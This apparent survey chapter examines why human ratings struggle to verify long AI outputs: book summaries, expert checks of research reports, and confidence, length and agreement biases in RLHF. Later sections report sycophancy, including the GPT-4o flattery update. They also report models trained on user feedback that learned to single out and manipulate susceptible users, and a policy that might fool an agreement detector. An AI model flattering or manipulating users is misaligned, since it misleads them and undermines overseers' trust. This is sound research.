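People who haven't read the book can judge a summary's coherence much faster. For *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), proofreaders marked confusing parts of GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, taking about half an hour per summary. They marked 353 problems in summaries built by merging and 840 in those built by updating a running summary chunk by chunk. But a false statement that fit the rest of the summary would go unmarked, so training a model on these labels would reward summaries that read well even if they were inaccurate.

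### When the model can read the whole book

Recent models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need the tree. That should prevent mistakes like the marriage proposal, which come from missing context. But the rater still can't read the book for every label, and now has no intermediate summaries to consult.

Seeing more of the book at once doesn't guarantee a more faithful summary either. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 worked in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in chunks of 100,000, yet the claims in their summaries were faithful equally often. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had fewer problems with chronology but more omissions. Chunk size wasn't the only difference, since these are different models. Claude 3 Opus, which usually had the whole book available, overemphasised the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries.

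Kim and colleagues generated those summaries in February 2024, and newer studies mostly use automatic judges instead of readers. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 for sentences in book-length summaries, with GPT-4o scoring highest. These scores look much worse than the readers' verdicts on Claude 3 Opus, but we can't infer a decline because the two studies scored different units and used different kinds of judge.

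Famous books add another complication because a model may already know the plot. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The judges, also models, usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics they often preferred the ones written from memory. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a long document, especially one that nobody has summarised before.

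If models could reliably find the errors in a long summary, raters might not have to. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this on 600 summaries of fiction, half of which contain errors, many inserted deliberately by models. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and sound summaries, where guessing scores 0.5. With sources of about 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat scored 0.74 and DeepSeek-v4-flash 0.83. These scores are useful but well short of reliable, though stronger models have come out since. Only 100 summaries had sources of that length, so each score could be off by about 0.08.

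The same benchmark also tests splitting directly. A program cut each summary into short pieces, matched each piece with a block of the source, and accepted the summary only if the model accepted every piece. For sources of about 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to 0.51, while GPT-5.2-chat's rose from 0.81 to 0.83. *LongNovel* attributes the drop to mistakes accumulating over many small decisions. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound pieces would reject 64% of sound summaries with 50 pieces each. Requiring every piece to pass is therefore worthwhile only if the small judgements are very accurate, whether a model or a person makes them.

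### Marking errors within a single answer

Raters can also split their judgement of an answer without splitting the task that produced it. An ordinary preference comparison gives a long answer with one false sentence the same kind of label as one that is wrong throughout. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark where the errors were and what type they belonged to. (The lead author is a different Wu from the one who led the book study.)

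The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using passages that contained the relevant information. Raters marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text within parts of sentences. They marked false or unverifiable statements by sentence, and noted missing information for the answer as a whole. Separate reward models learned to predict each of the three types. Leaving aside the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the total reward for an answer is

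Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ Rₖ(j)

where Rₖ(j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j, and wₖ is that model's weight. The factual reward model gives +1 to a sentence it considers free of errors and −1 to one it considers false, with a weight of 0.5. If it flags one sentence in a four-sentence answer, the factual part of the reward is 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 1. Training also assigns the −0.5 to the end of the flagged sentence, so the policy gets a signal about where it went wrong.

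Wu and colleagues compared training on fine-grained feedback with RLHF on overall preferences from the same raters, using T5-large, a small language model. Raters found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained on fine-grained feedback. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

Overall preferences were closer. Raters preferred the fine-grained version in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other version in 24.5% (49), and called the remaining 45% ties. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. The evidence that fine-grained feedback reduces particular kinds of error is stronger than the evidence that it produces answers people prefer overall.

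The reward models may explain part of the difference. The one trained on overall preferences predicted raters' choices only 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the one for completeness reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. Raters also agreed with each other more on specific types of error than on which answer was better. This supports the idea that an overall comparison of long answers is a vague question. But the low accuracy also means that fine-grained feedback was tested against an unusually weak reward model, and a larger set of comparisons might have narrowed the gap.

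A separate experiment on toxic language shows the benefit of identifying where in a text the problem occurs. Rater skill did not affect the result, because an automatic classifier supplied the reward. Scoring the text after each sentence reduced the average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, whereas a single score for the whole text reduced it only to 0.130.

Several rewards are hard to combine because they conflict. Without the relevance model, answers became about three-quarters longer and copied heavily from the passages. The policy answered more directly without the factual model, but it made things up. Someone has to choose how much weight each reward gets, and that choice determines whether the policy writes short answers or thorough ones.

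Wu and colleagues say that fine-grained feedback takes no longer to collect than preferences, since raters spent about six minutes per question on either. But in that time a rater either marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs, so fine-grained feedback took more time per answer. They acknowledge that running several reward models takes more computing, though it added only about 1% to training time for the question-answering task. They also acknowledge that each new kind of task needs its own error types and level of detail, which take considerable work to define. Rubrics, which often have a model score the listed criteria, also take work to define for each kind of task.

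The raters in this study also had the passages needed to check each answer. Marking sentences helped them report errors they could already recognise. On an answer outside their field, they would leave a plausible false sentence unmarked, and a reward model trained on their marks would give it +1. Checking research reports claim by claim has the same problem, because the rater first has to find the evidence for each claim.

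## Research reports that specialists cannot verify unaided

AI agents write long, technical research reports by searching the web and combining many sources. A report may contain hundreds of factual claims. Its citations only partly help a reader check them, because a claim can rest on several sources together, and a cited source may be outdated or disputed. Developers can hire specialists who understand the subject to judge these reports, but checking them still takes a long time.

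### How many errors specialists miss

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how well specialists check such reports on their own. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author paper in their area. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they knew well, AI agents answered them with reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so apparently only five students took part.

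The specialists judged about 40 claims per report, 621 in all, deciding whether the published literature supported each one. Claims were more likely to be chosen if they were central to the report or if an automatic checker had flagged them as doubtful. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay.

Huang and colleagues tested the specialists with 143 claims, mixed in with the others, whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists labeled 87 of them (60.8%) correctly, despite reporting high confidence in their answers.

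Most of the hidden claims were real sentences from the reports with an error inserted. In one, Huang and colleagues swapped two studies, crediting each with the other's finding. In another, they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other hidden claims were true and easy to confirm, because each had a citation and made a narrow point, such as a single statistic.

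50% is the wrong baseline for judging the specialists' score of 60.8%, because the hidden claims weren't evenly divided between true and false. The plan was to have four false claims for every true one, and the final test set included 120 false and 23 true hidden claims. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, but the specialists had no reason to expect so many false ones. Among the other claims in the test set, 27% turned out to be unsupported, and someone who rejected claims at random at that rate would have scored only 34% on the hidden ones. The specialists scored well above that, so they clearly knew something.

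The false positive rate is more useful here, and the totals put limits on it. The specialists made 56 mistakes on 120 false claims and 23 true ones. If all the mistakes were on false claims, they accepted 47% of the false claims. If they instead got all 23 true claims wrong, they accepted 33 false claims, or 28%. The actual rate was probably closer to 47%, since the true claims were easy to confirm.

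About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how the team had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the labels, so their difficulty was in finding the errors rather than recognising them once someone pointed them out.

Specialists might catch more of the errors that agents make naturally, because the planted errors were deliberately subtle. They might also catch fewer, because natural errors include faulty reasoning across several papers, which is harder to check than a changed number.

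Even a small mismatch in expertise makes checking harder. In a pilot, annotators who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and less accurate on reports about retrieval (having a model look up documents before it answers), as were retrieval specialists on reports about reinforcement learning. Second annotators from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy. Few people are qualified to check any one report, and they may not judge it independently, so developers can't count on averaging their labels to remove mistakes.

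### Judging disputes instead of labelling from scratch

Huang and colleagues then gave the same specialists an easier task. In a procedure called audit-then-score, the specialists' labels are a first draft that AI agents can challenge:

1. Specialists label every claim unaided and give their reasons.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims by searching the literature, and gives a verdict and reasons for each.
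3. Where the agent disagrees with the current label, a specialist compares the two sets of reasons and adopts the agent's verdict only if its evidence is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the labels. The agent gets its score only at this point, so labels that it has helped to correct don't count against it.

The specialists repeated the audit with two stronger agents. They didn't know how good each agent was, and their instructions warned that the agents made mistakes and that the specialists' own earlier labels contained errors.

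| Round | Specialists' task | Claims needing their work | Share of their total time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audit a general-purpose agent (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audit a purpose-built agent (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | Audit the purpose-built agent (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first audit. That agent was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists did better with its help than they or the agent had done alone. Of the 56 hidden claims that the specialists had got wrong, the agent was right on 40, and the specialists accepted 32 of those corrections. On another 23 claims, the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong. The specialists kept their own answer on 19 of these and switched to the agent's wrong answer on four.

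The specialists and the agent both made the remaining 16 mistakes. The first audit corrected none of them because there was no dispute to judge. Audits therefore work best when the agent and the person make different mistakes, which may become less common if people increasingly rely on similar agents for their own research.

Specialists don't have to judge every dispute for accuracy to improve. Huang and colleagues estimated from the recorded decisions that judging a random half of the disputes in each round would have raised accuracy to 85.3% by the end, and that judging a quarter would have raised it to 76.2%.

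### What else could explain the improvement

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers working from scratch. Even the smallest increase, from 86% to 90.9%, is statistically significant when they allow for differences between reports (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9 points). But other things changed between rounds besides the specialists' task.

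The specialists also had more time. They returned to many of the same claims up to three times, and the audits took about half as long as the first round. No comparison group spent that extra time rechecking its own labels without an agent, so the study can't show how much rechecking alone would have helped.

The agents improved too, and the final labels may depend more on the agents' accuracy than on the specialists' judgement. In a separate experiment without people, agents audited each other. The auditing agent always did better than the agent it audited had done alone, and whether the stronger or the weaker agent was the auditor made little difference. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing two separate attempts at the same question, whoever compares them.

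The mix of hidden claims could also have inflated the scores. Because 84% of them were false, specialists who became more willing to reject claims would have scored higher even if they were no better at telling true from false. Reading an agent's objections might well have this effect. It could explain an improvement up to 84%, but not the final 90.9%, which required the specialists to accept at least 10 of the 23 true claims and reject at least 107 of the 120 false ones. Their false positive rate therefore fell from at least 28% at the start to at most 11% by the end, a large improvement whatever the cause.

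The labels on the ordinary claims deserve more caution because the agents helped write them. The purpose-built agent later scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, while the best competing system using the same model scored 69.1%. Some of that lead may be because specialists had already adopted the agent's arguments. The hidden claims don't have this problem because their labels were fixed in advance.

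A simpler explanation is that the agents did the searching. Like *DeepFact*, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) provides evidence that searching is the expensive part. Its annotators checked claims from chatbot answers from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim. Two other people then relabelled 50 of the claims with the relevant passage in front of them, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. Judging a claim against a passage is evidently much easier than finding the passage. However, people who all see the same passage can agree and still be wrong if it leaves out contrary evidence.

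### What it costs to rank reports

RLHF usually relies on overall preferences between answers rather than verdicts on single claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) collected such preferences at the Allen Institute for AI from five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 computer science questions, the experts read three reports, drawn from six AI systems, and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45–50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also judged relevance, coverage and citations separately.

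The experts earned about $31 an hour, so ranking three reports cost about $25. Each ranking gives three pairs, at about $8 a pair. A training set of 50,000 pairs would cost about $400,000 and take about 13,000 hours of expert time, with only one expert judging each pair. A leading developer could afford that, since it is less than the data contract that Lambert treats as small.

The larger problem is that $8 pays for very little fact-checking. Huang and colleagues' benchmark took over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At that rate, an expert could check two claims in the time that Hwang and colleagues' experts took to read and rank three reports. Many ordinary claims are quicker to check, but a ranking made in that time must still depend mostly on what an expert can tell from reading.

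Spending longer on spot checks would help only a little. Suppose 5% of the claims in one report are wrong and 15% in another, and an expert correctly checks two random claims from each. About 68% of the time, the expert will find the same number of errors in both reports, usually none, and will have to choose between them on other grounds. The check will favour the more accurate report 25% of the time and the less accurate one 7% of the time. At 25 minutes per claim, checking one pair of reports would cost about $50.

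### How much experts agree about reports

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts independently ranked each set of reports and agreed on 55.0% of pairs. Guessing would produce agreement on a third of pairs if the three possible verdicts, including a tie, were equally common.

Many of the disagreements were mild, including cases where one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving those cases half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, since half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The figure would make sense if those cases received full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs.

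Agreement also depends on which reports the experts compare. It was 73.1% when the analysis included only a strong system and a weak one, but 55.3% for the two best systems. RLHF often compares two answers from the same policy, and these may be even more alike than reports from the two best systems. Hwang and colleagues list agreement of 68%, 68.4% and 84% from three other benchmarks of research reports, each comparing only three or four systems. These differences don't necessarily mean that some raters were more careful.

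Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise matters. Four "near-experts" each judged reports on five benchmark questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" version, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well and judged the answers. Agreement between the experts and an AI judge about relevance, based on which passages each marked as irrelevant, rose from 43.3% to 54.7%. Each expert worked on different questions, so the comparison can't show whether deep experts agree more with one another.

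Expertise may not even be the reason that agreement with the AI judge improved. With 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The researchers also had to replace one system, Elicit, in the deep-expert version, and people and the AI judge had regularly disagreed about Elicit's reports. A rank correlation between the same relevance judgements fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

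Deep experts agreed with the AI judge on overall quality less often than near-experts did, at 57.3% compared with 65.0%. Experts also reviewed 151 passages on which they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance. Both groups insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more inclined to accept the AI judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. Near-experts may defer because they know less, or deep experts may be more reluctant to admit a mistake on their own topic.

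### Disagreements of taste and errors of fact

Experts can disagree about a report without either being wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. A developer could reasonably average these preferences or train different models for different readers, but averaging makes no sense when experts disagree about whether a claim is true.

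The largest of these datasets mostly captures differences of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, and three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. Before the experts saw the reports, reviewers and an AI checker removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the best two for each question. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore probably about which of two respectable reports was more useful.

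Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Kappa was 0.43, meaning that agreement was 43% of the way from chance to perfect. It was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35), which correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67% if chance agreement is 50%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law being easier to verify and the arts more subjective. That is plausible, but the gap is modest, and experts in law may instead share more conventions about what a good report looks like.

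People disagree about plain facts in long documents as well as about matters of taste. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers use human ratings of long text, and trained coders answered questions about what each paper reported. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paper gave the number of raters, the coders matched the lead researchers' answers about 80% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.5. These figures come from only five papers, but the kappa is barely higher than the 0.43 Lv and colleagues found for judgments of which report is better. Low agreement can therefore come from missed details, unclear instructions or real differences in taste, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

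Published studies often don't give readers enough information to tell these apart. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 basic details about the human ratings. The median paper reported seven. About half included the raters' guidelines, 46% reported how much raters agreed, and 6% mentioned filtering out low-quality ratings. The most common number of raters was three, and none of the papers reported calculating in advance how many ratings were needed. Some researchers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but the coders gave credit for any mention of a detail.

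Reporting agreement more often would not solve the problem for factual claims. Huang et al. measured errors using hidden claims with known answers, but didn't measure whether specialists agreed on those claims. Hwang et al. and Lv et al. measured agreement, but didn't independently establish which reports were more accurate. We therefore don't know how often specialists agree in preferring the less accurate report, which is the mistake that matters most for RLHF.

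### From evaluation to training labels

These studies were mainly about evaluation, though Lv and colleagues also used their comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. Some of the lessons apply directly to training. A developer who hires specialists can't assume their labels are factually reliable, even within their own field. Preferences between whole reports will mostly train a reward model to favour relevance, organisation and coverage. Training against that reward model can still make reports much more useful, but not necessarily more accurate.

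Hidden claims with known answers would also be useful in training data. They directly measure the raters' false positive rate, and they are fairly easy to make because the person inserting an error already knows the claim is false. The set should contain enough true claims to detect raters who reject everything, and 23 is rather few.

The 60.8% figure describes verdicts on single claims, most of them deliberately altered to be misleading, so it isn't an estimate of how many RLHF labels are wrong. A rater comparing two reports could miss the same errors and still choose the better report for other reasons, or could notice enough errors in one report to reject it.

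Random mistakes also do less harm in training, where they tend to average out, than in a benchmark, where a wrong label penalises any system that answers correctly. Without help, the specialists would still favour true claims over false ones if they accepted at least eight of the 23 true claims, which seems very likely. If their other mistakes were random, more labels of the same quality could produce a useful reward for factual accuracy.

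The raters' mistakes are unlikely to be entirely random, because some false claims are more convincing than others. The hidden claims were also a fixed set, but a policy's writing keeps changing during training. If training rewards convincing errors, the raters' false positive rate will rise even if they are just as careful. None of these studies measured that effect, so a false positive rate measured before training may understate the rate for reports that raters see afterwards.

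## Ratings that reward confidence, length and agreement

Specialists miss many errors even in their own field. An ordinary rater knows less about the subject and may have only a few minutes, but still has to pick an answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a confident tone, length, and agreement with the user sway raters who don't check the content.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

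*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how the confidence of an answer's tone affects the errors people report. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or to use simple words or technical language. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 answers themselves.

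| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone of the answers became more confident, crowdworkers reported fewer errors, although the researchers found more. If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with up to 57% of the faulty cautious ones. Technical language made little difference to the crowdworkers, so not every sign of expertise has this effect.

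The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise in real errors could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their checks. But if the crowdworkers were right, authoritative answers would contain about a third as many errors as cautious ones, and the researchers' careful checks don't suggest anything close to that.

Lack of time is a likely cause. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. No comparison group had more time, so the study can't show how much extra time would have helped.

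In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers to a different prompt. The answers were irrelevant, but crowdworkers also marked them as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression apparently affected their specific judgements, which is a problem for methods that ask raters to mark each type of error separately.

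### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

Raters who judge by overall impression may not be able to say what their ratings were based on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026; a different Wu from the two cited earlier) tested this with a psychology method called choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. When they were asked to explain their choices, on four of the pairs they were shown the answer they had rejected and told they had selected it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

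This doesn't mean that 91% of their preferences were arbitrary. In 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, although the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases they defended the answer on the screen, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire.

The swap also happened after people had made their choice, so in ordinary data collection the correct label would already have been recorded. How often raters would choose differently if they saw the same pair again matters more for RLHF, and Wu leaves that to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the preferences were weak. The swaps are better evidence that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes.

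In a separate experiment on how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy on unseen comparisons changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

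Wu takes this as a warning that accuracy can hide corrupted labels. It is also roughly what we should expect from random errors. Reversing a quarter of the labels turns a 60–40 split into 55–45, which halves the reward gap but leaves the same answer ahead. Errors on close calls did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Answers that raters can't check may well produce many close calls.

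### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes just from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes for answers to technical questions, and artificially generated comparisons of dialogue. Answers became longer in all three settings, and on general questions the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

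To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Improvements within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the figure to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

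Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length. If L is 156 tokens, for example, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5. On general questions, AI judges used in place of human raters preferred answers produced after training on this score to the starting policy's answers 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred those from ordinary RLHF (58%). On dialogue, the figures were 64% for training on this score and 63% for ordinary RLHF.

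A preference for long answers can explain at most part of the judges' choices. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced even longer text on general questions (141 tokens instead of 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length under a KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers, since padding and repetition would have taken it too far from the starting policy. Raters and judges are probably rewarding some real content in long answers, though nobody checked whether it was accurate.

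The human raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. The model's predictions had low confidence for most of the comparisons it trained on. Its high-confidence predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when the rater had chosen the shorter one. Training turned a slight bias in the ratings into a strong one in the reward, probably because the raters' other reasons for their choices were harder to learn.

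### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in preference data that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held fixed.

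Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether raters preferred it. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured answers that GPT-4 labelled as truthful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. To make the endorsements persuasive, the researchers picked each from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

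The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so a wish to be flattered can't easily explain their errors. Some may have found the false argument convincing, and telling raters to disregard flattery wouldn't help in those cases.

Agreement is also often the right response, because users are often right. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human preferences on how far each agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

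| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues studied, favoured agreement much more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral one. This weakens the idea that raters reward agreement whether or not the user's claim is valid. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items, so differences of two or three points don't mean much, but the Chatbot Arena figure is far too large to dismiss as grading error.

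Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model can learn to score agreement highly whatever the claim, even from a dataset full of valid claims, where raters had good reasons to reward agreement. Raters who can't tell valid claims from invalid ones will do little to correct this.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

Optimising against a reward model can reduce some forms of sycophancy and increase others. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed with users' wrong suggestions less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it increasingly praised texts that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem.

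Shapira and colleagues derive a condition for when agreement rises. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse it. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so after training the share is

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that endorse the belief, and m₀ is the average over answers that correct it. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

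When β is large, only the average scores matter, and the average log-odds described earlier determine which kind of answer has the higher average. This assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, but the result still holds when the fit is moderately bad. Suppose every preference lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predicted preferences are off by two percentage points on average. An average log-odds above 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22, equivalent to a 55–45 split, then guarantees that endorsements have a higher average score.

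When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every response that corrects the belief scores 1, while nine in ten responses that endorse it score 0 and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 4. Endorsements then average only 0.4. If the policy starts by endorsing the belief 20% of the time, training with β = 10 lowers that to 19%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 37%. A developer who tested only light optimisation, such as β = 10, would wrongly conclude that training makes endorsements less common.

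Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses the false belief. The smallest penalty that stops endorsement from rising is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.85 and returns the share of endorsing answers to 20%. The penalised policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting policy did, so it should keep as much as possible of RLHF's improvement.

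They haven't trained a policy this way, and they warn that a policy might learn to fool the system that detects agreement. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy that the starting policy had.

A bigger difficulty for answers that are hard to check is that the developer has to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to prompts containing a false belief. Developers can do this for common misconceptions, but not for claims that neither they nor the raters can assess. Penalising agreement on every prompt would also penalise the policy for agreeing with users who are right.

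### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. That person may favour an answer because it repeats their mistake. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits this, though the three datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

OpenAI had trouble with this kind of feedback in 2025. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took about 24 hours.

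The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

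A new reward can make a model more flattering without being wrong most of the time. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the two rewards are combined in a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's diagnosis of GPT-4o, because they would have to retrain the model without the thumbs reward.

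*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style but hadn't specifically mentioned sycophancy, and its automated evaluations found no problem. It released the model because of positive A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Much like the thumbs reward, those tests relied on whether users liked the answers at the time, so they were unlikely to expose a fault in that reward.

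In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, strengthen safeguards for honesty, and give users more ways to test models before release. More user testing will help only if OpenAI asks users something other than which answer they like. The company also said it would make personal advice a bigger part of its safety work, because people were relying on ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

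The episode shows how user feedback differs from paid rating. A developer can instruct paid raters to penalise flattery and test them with answers known to be wrong. Users get no such instructions, and they choose which answers to rate. Someone who has just learned that their business plan won't work may click thumbs-down on a good answer. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

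A policy can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often that happens in deployed products.

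### What length and style controls can fix

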